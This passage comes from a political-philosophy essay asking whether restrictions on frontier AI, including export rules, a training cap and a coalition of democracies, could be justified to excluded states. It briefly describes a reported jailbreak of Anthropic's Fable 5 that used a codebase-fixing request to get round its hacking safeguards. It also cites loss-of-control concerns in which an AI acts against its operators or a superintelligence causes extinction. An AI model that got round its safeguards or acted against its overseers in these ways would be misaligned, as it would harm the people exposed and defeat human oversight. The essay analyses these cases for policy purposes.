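Bajaj and Rossi object to that argument too. Like Besch, they point out that people dispute the right to justification. They add that anyone who bases a law on it therefore seems to break Forst's own rule against projecting one's reasons onto others. They imagine a tax dispute between Maxine, who accepts Forst's standard, and Shivani, a utilitarian, who judges policies by how much good they do overall. If Maxine insists on her policy, Shivani can accuse her of privileging her own creed. A utilitarian government could similarly tell Arvenia that it had picked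 the limit that would save the most lives, and that whether Arvenia could accept the limit was irrelevant.

Forst had already told Laden that one can reject people's arguments without disrespecting the people who make them. Maxine can reject Shivani's utilitarianism and still owe her a hearing, whereas Shivani might ignore Maxine whenever that did enough good. This is an attractive feature of Forst's view, but it does not force Shivani to accept the view. She can also complain without contradicting herself if Maxine ignores her, because she is only holding Maxine to Maxine's own rule. People do not accept the right to justification merely by joining an argument.

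Azmanova (2018), in *Relational, structural and systemic forms of power*, thinks Forst's approach works well when some people have power over others, but not when a system constrains everyone, including the winners. Her example is capitalism, in which owners as well as workers must serve the competition for profit. The race to build AI may be similar. If Arvenia asks the United States why it won't slow down, the United States can point to China, and China can point back, and both may be sincere. Arvenia could still ask both together why they have not agreed to stop.

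### Nagel's limit on justice

All these critics assume that outsiders have some claim on the rule-makers. Nagel doubts that outsiders have a claim of justice. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), which Forst quotes, he limits justice to people who stand in "a strong political relation", which exists when a state makes law in its citizens' name and forces that law on them. A Swede who dislikes her country's tax system can't opt out of it, and the state treats her as one of its authors. She may therefore ask why she should accept being worse off under it.

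Nagel himself applies this to immigration. A country enforces its entry rules against foreigners, but it doesn't make those rules in their name or ask them to uphold them. So it need not explain to them why they should accept the rules, as long as it respects their basic human rights. Export controls look similar. The four chip-making states don't claim to speak for Arvenia or ask it to approve the controls. Nagel does think we have humanitarian duties to people everywhere, so the four might have to send food in a famine, but they would not have to defend their chip policy to the people it disadvantages.

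Forst replies that common institutions are the remedy for injustice, so Nagel is using a conclusion as a premise. He distinguishes institutions that realise justice from practices that make it necessary. A court that could hear Arvenia's complaint would help realise justice, while the power of a few governments over the world's chips may be a practice that makes it necessary. Forst has to show only that some people dominate others, not that the world already has a political structure like a state's, which he thinks would be very hard to prove.

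Nagel can reply that people without a common government may still complain of violence or theft, because these violate human rights. Such complaints have nothing to do with the fair shares that fellow citizens owe one another, so the charge of circularity is not quite decisive. But this reply doesn't answer Arvenia's complaint. Arvenia is not asking for an equal share of the world's chips, but for the reason the four may stop it from using more than 10,000. They can owe it that explanation without owing it a share, just as a man who blocks his neighbour's drive owes her an explanation even if he owes her none of his income.

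Nagel's view also oddly implies that a government may owe foreigners less if it openly disregards them. Supporters of a worldwide training cap, by contrast, say they are protecting all of humanity, and they want to impose the cap on countries that would prefer to stay out. They come close to making law in Arvenia's name and forcing it on Arvenia, the two things that Nagel thinks create a duty to justify.

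### What a better justification could change

Suppose the four improve their reasons and the hearing they offer as far as they can. They explain the limit in words a farmer can follow, pay for Arvenia's engineers, stop talking about responsible states, and apply the limit to their own data centres. Olson and Allen would have much less to complain about, though Allen would keep looking for unnoticed assumptions. Lefkowitz would have some of the evidence of good faith he asks for, and Nagel would think the four had done more than they had to.

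Abizadeh would still object that Arvenians had no part in making the limit, and that no explanation can change that. A government that thinks only its own acceptance can bind it might find the explanation convincing and still refuse to sign. The utilitarian would consider the explanation courteous but unnecessary. The United States and China could also explain honestly to everyone why they were racing without stopping.

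## The reasons given in public for restricting frontier AI

An excluded state has to deal with the real reasons that governments, researchers and company heads have given for restricting frontier AI. The four chip-making states are invented, so their reasons can be chosen to suit the argument. A rule's public rationale is the reasons its makers have stated openly, as opposed to their motives or secret evidence.

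The public reasons for restricting frontier AI fall into four kinds. The first is misuse, since criminals or terrorists might use a model to design a virus or break into a power grid. The second is loss of control, where an AI system might act against the wishes of the people running it and they could not stop it. The third is instability between great powers, where countries racing to build AI might attack each other for fear of falling behind. The fourth is national advantage, which means keeping one country or group of allies ahead of its rivals. Concern about a rival army's use of AI could fit more than one of these kinds, but it probably belongs under national advantage, because governments that object to it usually want the same tools for their own armies.

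### The diffusion rule and its tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, set out the American government's reasons for restricting frontier AI at length. The rule's worldwide licence requirement was much looser for some countries than for others.

The top tier contained eighteen places besides the United States, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and ten members of the European Union. Companies there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which stayed under existing strict rules. All other countries were in the middle tier. Buyers there could get a small number of chips if the seller notified BIS, and could place larger orders until their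 country had used up a quota for 2025 to 2027. Buyers that agreed to strict security measures could get more. BIS said this would let middle-tier countries "develop any AI models short of the frontier". The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) counted 120 affected countries, including China and 17 of the EU's 27 members.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its case with misuse, citing the view of US intelligence agencies that AI could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. For instance, a model trained on biological data might give them a protocol and help them when an experiment went wrong. BIS also listed cyberattacks, mass surveillance and military uses. It came closest to raising loss of control when it quoted a presidential memorandum, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems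 lacked proper protections.

Portugal is an American ally and an unlikely source of these dangers, so BIS needed a further reason to give it a quota. It argued that exporting the best models, or the means to make them, always increases the risk of theft or diversion (goods reaching someone not supposed to have them), even when the buyer is vetted and the country has good export controls. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and a thief who copies a model's weights can send them anywhere at once. On this reasoning, Portugal needs a quota because of who might get hold of chips there, whatever the Portuguese intend. BIS also hoped to gain time for people to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world.

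BIS also justified the rule by national advantage. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats technological leadership as part of national security, and BIS said that American security required the country to keep its lead in AI. The rule's criteria for the top tier reflected both concerns. A top-tier country needed government measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI for the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

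BIS did point to benefits for the countries it restricted. It expected AI to improve medicine, education and climate forecasts around the world, and the rule put no new limits on using American models over the internet, so a Portuguese hospital could keep using an American model even if no Portuguese company could train a similar one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) developed the rule within the US government. Over about a year it consulted the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts, and its account of this review mentions no foreign government. Foreign governments could respond once the rule was published, on the same terms as anyone else. BIS (2025) invited the public to an online briefing on January 15, 2025, and took written comments until May 15, when most of the rule's requirements were due to start. The docket shows 67 comments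 (BIS, 2025).

European governments also objected in public, mostly to the tier they had been placed in. The European Commission's *Joint Statement* by Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, issued on the day the United States adopted the measures, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said that the Commission had already raised its concerns with the Biden administration. In a statement published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania worried about artificial divisions in the EU's single market and damage to their own AI industries. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign affairs institute PISM, added that middle-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models.

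On May 13, two days before comments were due, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", which the Europeans had also complained about. The bureau also promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries", keep it from adversaries and "maintain global AI dominance".

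### The chip rules that followed

National advantage can be a reason to sell chips as well as to withhold them. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and agreed to consider applications case by case if the applicant met certain conditions. It said the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". A year earlier, BIS had used American leadership to help justify restricting exports to most of the world.

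The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, again based restrictions on what rival governments might do. Its stated concern is that companies from arms-embargoed countries could use chips in foreign data centres to train models for military or intelligence work. The dangers it lists include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that these do not pose the same threat.

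BIS gives a different reason for requiring licences for Malaysia and the four other countries the rule names. It says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is a narrower version of the argument that had applied to Portugal.

The rule is written mainly for exporters, chipmakers and data centres, but it also addresses governments, and it gives Malaysia a warning along with a reason. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system, and it can add more countries to the five.

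Malaysia can submit comments on the rule to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

Singapore publicly answered the charge of diversion. Ang quotes a government spokesperson who called the country "a trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. A government can contest this charge using what it knows about its own ports and companies.

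### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two finished models. In April, Anthropic had given a few companies and agencies access to Mythos so they could repair their own systems. It did not want to release the model generally because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block those hacking abilities. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, and only selected users could get it.

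On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients that giving a foreign employee in the United States access to such a model could count as an export.

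The public learned the US government's reasons mostly from Anthropic, the company the government had ordered to stop. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the official justification as concern over technologies "essential to the national security of the United States".

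Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic looked at a demonstration, which turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

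The order is hard to classify because its public rationale is so short. A jailbreak that helps people attack computers suggests the concern was misuse, but the order barred people by nationality, so it did not bar American criminals. National advantage would better explain why the order treated Americans and foreigners differently. The government may have had both reasons in mind.

Anthropic objected to the decision and to how the government had made it. It argued that no company could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw one from hundreds of millions of people. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

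Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, noted that it was willing to export advanced AI chips to China but wanted to keep Britain from using the best American models.

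The government then retreated in two steps, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of large companies and agencies, all American. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the order in another letter. Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide by the next day, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to offer Mythos to more organisations, including some abroad.

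Allied governments seem to have heard very little from Washington in the meantime. The order was a letter to one company and, unlike the chip rules, had no public comment period. Chatham House mentions no separate explanation to allies, although the order also shut out foreign cyber defenders who were Anthropic's partners. The EU had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but the order, as Anthropic quotes it, made no exception for people like the institute's testers.

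European leaders had an obvious chance to ask for reasons at the G7 summit in Évian, France, where they met Trump, Amodei and other AI company heads. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The White House and Anthropic were reportedly working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. Chatham House reports that the summit also included talk of a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable AI.

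People abroad reacted more to the American government's power over the models than to the danger it had cited. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that also draws on Carnegie Endowment research, says the main international concern was an American "kill switch". The episode strengthened the case for AI sovereignty, which roughly means having enough control over AI not to depend on someone else's decisions. The memo adds that debates about sovereignty in many middle powers and poorer countries have rarely focused on catastrophic risks, which people often see as remote or less urgent than access and economic dependence. RUSI thinks the cut-off will encourage countries to build their own models or rely on ones they can download, many of which are Chinese.

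### Reasons from outside government

Loss of control and instability between great powers are a small part of the reasons given for these American rules. Researchers and company heads say more about both.

Scher and colleagues propose a training cap mainly because they worry about loss of control. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) might pursue goals nobody intended and cause human extinction. They also cite misuse and geopolitical instability. Their draft mainly addresses the United States and China, but the same reasons are meant to justify sanctions against countries that stay out.

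On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, citing loss of control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They addressed the proposal to rival companies, and the limits would apply to those that build frontier AI, not to countries that lack it.

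Instability between great powers is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals, who might be dominated if it succeeded or die along with everyone else if it lost control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and eventually by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that fear of sabotage will deter reckless bids for superintelligence.

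They also use the other kinds of reason. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors, which they think rival powers each have reason to do. They also want the United States to stay competitive, partly by making more of its own chips. Their readers are mainly American security policymakers. A small country could not threaten a superpower's data centres, so it would have no part in the stand-off, but it would have to live with whatever the powers decided about chips.

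In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that democracies in general should have the advantage in AI. He wants them to form a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making equipment. In one place he writes of denying these to everyone outside the coalition, and in another of denying them to adversaries. The difference would matter a great deal to a country like Arvenia, which is neither a member nor an adversary.

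Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He says a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that dictators could use AI to make their rule permanent. The coalition would also work together against misuse and loss of control, for example by tracking terrorists who try to make biological weapons with AI.

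Amodei's essay, published in June 2026, is mostly about American policy, though he thinks much of it applies elsewhere. Outsiders could join the coalition he proposes by meeting its standards, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, and wants to make staying out less and less attractive. But he describes no way for outsiders to challenge the standards before accepting them.

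Ryan (2026) criticised this plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute. An engineered virus would not stop at the coalition's borders, so inspectors need to see what is happening in countries the coalition does not trust. Ryan also argues that those expected to obey the rules need some part in shaping them, which is close to Forst's demand for co-authorship. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, however imperfect, included rivals as well as allies.

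Ryan concedes that inspection may be very hard. Countries spent a decade negotiating a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. He takes this difficulty as a reason to start early.

Ryan also complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have hospitals that could not cope with an epidemic and weak defences against cyberattacks, so they are among the countries most exposed to the dangers Amodei describes. Ryan would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that has broader support than any one coalition and works with the United Nations.

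## Whether excluded states could reasonably reject those reasons

Even if all the dangers are as real as the people who cite them believe, an excluded state could still ask whether they justify the particular rule it has to obey, because a good reason to limit AI may not justify exempting some countries.

Most proposals resemble one of three rules. A members-only rule allows a group of countries to build frontier AI and bars the rest. The coalition of democracies that Amodei wants could adopt such a rule. A common limit, such as the training cap in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, bars everyone from training a model above a certain size. A joint project allows only a single developer to build frontier AI, and many countries supervise it together and share its benefits.

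The table gives a verdict on whether each reason justifies each rule. A reason passes if Arvenia's likely objections to it would fail reciprocity or generality. Forst holds that no one may run these tests alone, so the verdicts are guesses about which reasons would survive a fair hearing.

| Reason | Members-only rule | Common limit | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Doubtful | Doubtful | Passes |
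| Loss of control | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful |
| Instability between great powers | Fails | Passes | Doubtful |
| National advantage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

National advantage cannot justify any rule to every country, because countries cannot all be ahead. If the United States claims a right to lead, it has to deny the same right to Arvenia. This reason fails even for a common limit, which leading countries might favour because a freeze would keep them ahead. Scher and colleagues don't argue this way, and they list giving up the American lead among their treaty's drawbacks. A common limit could still be justified as a way to prevent extinction, though Arvenia would have good grounds to ask who chose the figure and why.

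A government could restate its appeal to national advantage as a fear that a dictator will get the best AI and dominate everyone. Arvenians can share that fear and also fear the coalition. Amodei's comparison of medieval swordsmen with modern Marines would describe Arvenia facing the coalition as well as Arvenia facing a dictator.

The risk of instability is a poor reason for a members-only rule. If a great power is outside the group, the rule gives it a motive for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. If all the great powers are inside, they can go on racing, and excluding a state such as Portugal does not make their rivalry more stable.

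A common limit would stop the race, and small countries would suffer in a war between large ones. Arvenia might object that nobody fears its data centre, but if Arvenia were exempt, a great power could move its project there.

A joint project would also end the race. But if its computers were all in Nevada, an American president could send soldiers to seize them once the project succeeded, and everyone else would face the monopoly they had feared. The countries might prevent this by dividing the computers among several sites so that no site could run the model alone. Whether excluded states could reasonably reject this reason depends on how well that would work.

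### Misuse and the old models

Each place that holds a dangerous model gives thieves another target, and a virus engineered with a stolen model would kill Arvenians too. This reason supports excluding a country that can't or won't guard its models. A country that guards them as well as the members do could reasonably object, since a new data centre in Texas also gives thieves another target. The risk of misuse therefore supports a security standard more than a list of countries. Hendrycks and colleagues count "small pariah states" as rogue actors along with terrorists, and some governments probably belong in that group. But a state could reasonably ask who put it there and on what evidence.

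Preventing misuse is a doubtful reason for a common limit because the limit may be much broader than the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe narrower measures, including tracking chips, guarding model weights, and training AI systems to refuse harmful requests. If these worked almost as well, Arvenia could reject a limit that also stopped it from training a model of crop disease. Its objection would be much weaker if they didn't, and Scher and colleagues note that the safeguards on today's models are still fairly easy to get round.

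A joint project protects better against misuse because there is only one set of weights to guard, and the countries could share vaccines and other defences it helped to develop.

Loss of control is a good reason for a common limit, since it threatens everyone and the limit binds everyone. But excluded states still have one objection, which is that the limit applies to new training, so American and Chinese companies could keep using the large models they already have. If a valley is running low on water and three farms have deep wells, a ban on new wells applies to every farm but hurts only those without one. Those farms can't reasonably demand their own wells if more drilling would ruin the valley, but they can demand some of the water. Similarly, Arvenia could claim the use of existing models on fair terms. Scher and colleagues would offer such access as a reward for joining, but by the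 test of reciprocity, the countries that have the models owe it.

### Why few developers are safer than many

The strongest argument for a members-only rule comes from simple probability. Suppose each developer of frontier AI has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, and suppose these chances are independent. The world survives only if every developer avoids catastrophe. One developer avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* developers all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The total risk is therefore:

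1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

If *p* is 1%, two developers both avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 × 0.99, which leaves a total risk of about 2%. The risk is about 18% with twenty developers and 63% with a hundred.

Now suppose there are two developers and Arvenia wants to become the third. The total risk would rise from 1.99% to 2.97%, which means nearly 80 million more expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Better crop forecasts seem a weak reason to accept that increase, and Arvenians would share the risk with everyone else.

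The chances may not be independent. If all twenty developers used the same training method with the same hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together, and the total risk would be closer to that of a single developer. Competition could instead raise the total risk. If rushing to beat rivals raised each developer's chance of catastrophe to 2%, the total risk would be 33%. Still, fewer developers are safer unless all of them would fail in exactly the same circumstances.

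But the risk in the formula depends on the number of developers, whichever countries they are in. Suppose the United States and China each have five AI companies and no other country has any. The total risk is then 9.6%. An Arvenian company would add 0.9 percentage points, and closing one American company would lower the risk by about the same amount. If the United States won't close one of its five companies to reduce the risk by that much, it can't easily ask Arvenia to give up its only one.

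The total risk also does not depend on which countries the developers belong to. If Arvenia replaced one of the two original developers and had the same 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would still be 1.99%. The risk argument therefore supports having few developers, but the members need a separate argument for why they should be those developers.

### Which few

The members might argue that their AI companies already exist. This reason has some force, because closing a working company does more damage than stopping one that hasn't started, and hospitals, including some in Arvenia, may depend on its models. But that justifies keeping the old models running, not training new and more dangerous ones. A permanent right to build would rest only on the members having started first, and they would not have accepted that reason from Arvenia if Arvenia had been first. Any country that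 expected such a rule would also rush to start building before the deadline, which would increase the number of developers.

A more promising answer is that the members have better safeguards, since *p* need not be the same for everyone. Suppose the two existing developers each have a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, while an inexperienced Arvenian developer has a 5% chance. Admitting Arvenia would raise the total risk from 2% to 6.9%, and Arvenia could not reasonably ask other people to accept that. But suppose a careful Brazilian developer has a 0.5% chance. Letting it replace one of the two would cut the total to 1.5%, so members who had relied on the argument about safeguards would have to give up a place.

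Safeguards therefore support a test that is open to every country, that members must also pass, and that is run by examiners who don't work for the members. A coalition that outsiders can join by meeting its standards already satisfies part of this requirement. But a test wouldn't be enough, because if twenty developers passed and each still carried a 1% risk, the combined risk would again be 18%. The number of places would also have to be limited, and the places shared fairly.

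The members might also say that they are more accountable, because voters and courts can punish a democratic government that takes reckless risks. This is a good answer to an American, but a farmer in Arvenia can't vote in American elections. It may reassure her a little, because a government used to criticism at home may be more careful. It is also a strong objection to the general who rules her country. But it does not explain why democracies such as Brazil and Portugal should be excluded, or why China should be included in a US–Chinese arrangement. Ryan adds that a coalition weakens its claim to democratic authority when it shuts others out of making the rules.

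A lottery would favour nobody. With two places, each of the 193 members of the United Nations would have about a 1% chance of winning one. But a winner such as Nauru could do little with its place except sell it, so it would be more sensible to give every country a share in the few projects that exist, which is close to a joint project. The risk of losing control can therefore justify a temporary members-only rule, if the test for membership is fair and the members share the benefits, but not a permanent one.

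### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

On the same assumptions, even a joint project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, while a strict common limit might have almost none. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism can help assess whether people could reasonably reject a project on those terms. It holds that an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

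Scanlon's view resembles Forst's, but Scanlon explains more about how to compare objections. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) describes two constraints. Only the reasons of single individuals count, so nobody may kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. And a person can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

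On this view, each person can complain only that an Arvenian developer would raise their own chance of dying by about one percentage point, and nobody can complain of the total of 80 million deaths. This makes the case against Arvenia weaker than it looked.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge such complaints before or after people know the outcome. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. A safe vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death.

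Frick would choose the risky vaccine, because anyone thinking only of one child's interests would choose it for her, and the same is true of every child. But about a thousand children will end up dead, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg, so someone who judges complaints by the outcome would choose the safe vaccine. Scanlon took that side in 1998 but later changed his mind, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credited Frick for the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now judge risks beforehand or combine the two approaches.

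Frick sharply distinguishes the risky vaccine, which could fail any child, from a third vaccine that cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail a thousand whom the doctors can name. Those thousand children can object in advance because the third vaccine offers them nothing. A members-only rule that names the excluded countries is similar. A lottery for places would be more like the risky vaccine, because every country would have a chance.

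Rüger is not convinced that ignorance of the names should matter so much. If the doctors had identified the thousand children but lost the records, Frick's view would then allow the vaccine, even though nothing about the vaccine had changed.

In another of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes. You must let him either kill the one in the weakest box or leave the other 25 with a minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists would save her life. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. On a scale where full health is 10, disfigurement is 9.5 and death is 0, letting one hostage die gives each an expected score of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if the villain disfigures the rest. Under Frick's approach, you would therefore let the hostage die. Rüger thinks it should make no difference that nobody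 can see who it is.

Rüger seems right about the hostages. A lottery would also do little for the countries that lost, since they would be just as poor as if the members had excluded them by name. It would be a fairer way to choose, but the losers would still need a share of the benefits.

The two approaches disagree less about extinction than about vaccines. A vaccine that poses a million separate risks is almost sure to kill somebody. A 1% chance that an AI system kills everyone is a single risk with the same outcome for all, so probably nobody would die. Endörfer suggests that people who judge by outcomes should count a harm in full only when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and may otherwise discount it by its probability. On either approach, then, each person could object to a 1% chance of death but not to death itself.

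### Lost medicine against the risk of catastrophe

An Arvenian farmer could lose a good deal if her country can't build frontier AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that an Arvenian developer would bring new medicines and faster growth that cut her chance of dying young by three percentage points, but would also raise everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one point. The farmer would be two points better off if Arvenia went ahead.

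A teacher in Brazil gets none of the medicine and bears the extra percentage point of risk. Her position is like that of Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example several contractualists discuss. Jeb never flies, but he lives under a flight path and might be killed by falling aeroplane debris. He can object to the risk beforehand because he expects no benefit from it. One reply is that he benefits from living in a society where everyone is free to pursue their own aims, even if that involves small risks to others. But in Endörfer's version of the example, Jeb's lifetime risk is one in a million, and the Brazilian teacher's risk is ten thousand times as great.

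Her complaint is serious, but the Arvenian farmer's is about twice as large. If nobody will give Arvenia the medicine, a contractualist might have to let this poor state build, even though that slightly endangers everyone.

Suppose the members share the medicine, and this gives the farmer almost all of her three points. An Arvenian developer would then bring her very little more but still add a point of risk. She would be safer without it, so she would have good reason to accept the limit for her own sake. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. The members can use this principle against Arvenia only if they supply the benefit.

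The comparison also shows why citizens don't always share their government's complaint about growth. If the general would keep most of the profits, the farmer might gain only half a point from Arvenian AI while still bearing a full point of risk. She would then be on the same side as the Brazilian teacher.

Judging the risks beforehand seems a better approach to AI limits than judging complaints by outcomes. If a limit delays new drugs, somebody will almost certainly die who could have lived, and judging by outcomes would count that person's complaint in full. The complaint against extinction would count only in proportion to the risk, perhaps 1% or 10%. One patient's almost certain death might then outweigh a 10% chance that everybody dies, which is hard to accept.

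But that approach has its own weakness, which Endörfer illustrates with Jeb. Suppose $500,000 would compensate Jeb for losing an arm to falling debris. An airline could promise to pay him that sum if he is injured, or it could pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million risk of injury. The two offers have the same expected value beforehand. But if Jeb then lost his arm, it would be callous to tell him that the 50 cents he had already received was his compensation.

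The members could make a promise about misuse like the larger one. If somebody used a member's model to start an epidemic in Arvenia, the members could pay for treatment and support the families of the dead. They could not make such a promise about extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to be compensated, so they have to provide in advance whatever they owe people for that risk.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which draws on a workshop, recommends public datasets and models that countries could adapt for health and farming, computing credits, and a patent pool like those that helped poor countries get medicines. It warns that poor countries may be excluded from AI and exposed to its harms at the same time. Some of this sharing conflicts with the aim of preventing misuse, since nobody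 can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The members could share crop forecasts and drug designs freely but keep the most dangerous models on their own computers.

The risk of losing control of AI still makes it doubtful that a joint project is justified, because the countries could wait instead. Suppose ten more years of research would cut the project's chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, lowering everyone's risk by 0.9 percentage points. If existing AI could provide most of the medicine in the meantime, the farmer should prefer to wait. If the delay in medicine would raise her risk by three points, she should not. Scher and colleagues think that a halt might have to last for decades, and many people who are ill now would die before it ended.

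### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt to make a rule that privileges some states acceptable to the rest. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In return, Article IV affirmed the other members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and in Article VI all members promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The treaty therefore began unequal but was supposed to lead towards the same rule for everyone.

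BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear weapons, stresses in *A Broken Bargain?* that these terms depend on one another. States without the bomb agreed not to acquire it on the understanding that the nuclear states would make progress too. If the nuclear states don't, the treaty is still law, but the others have less reason to regard it as fair.

The promise of disarmament has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement. BASIC reports that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its weapons and that several, including China, are building more. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York that spring to review the treaty, but the conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, as the previous two had.

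*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. But the five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to cut specific disarmament commitments from the draft. By the end, the draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that the five removed even mild requests for more transparency and accountability.

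The states without nuclear weapons did win some arguments. The United States tried to remove from the draft a call for the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, but the other states kept it in. The draft also provided for face-to-face discussion of the nuclear powers' reports at the next review conference, in 2031. That discussion would have been a modest chance to demand reasons, but the conference failed to adopt the document.

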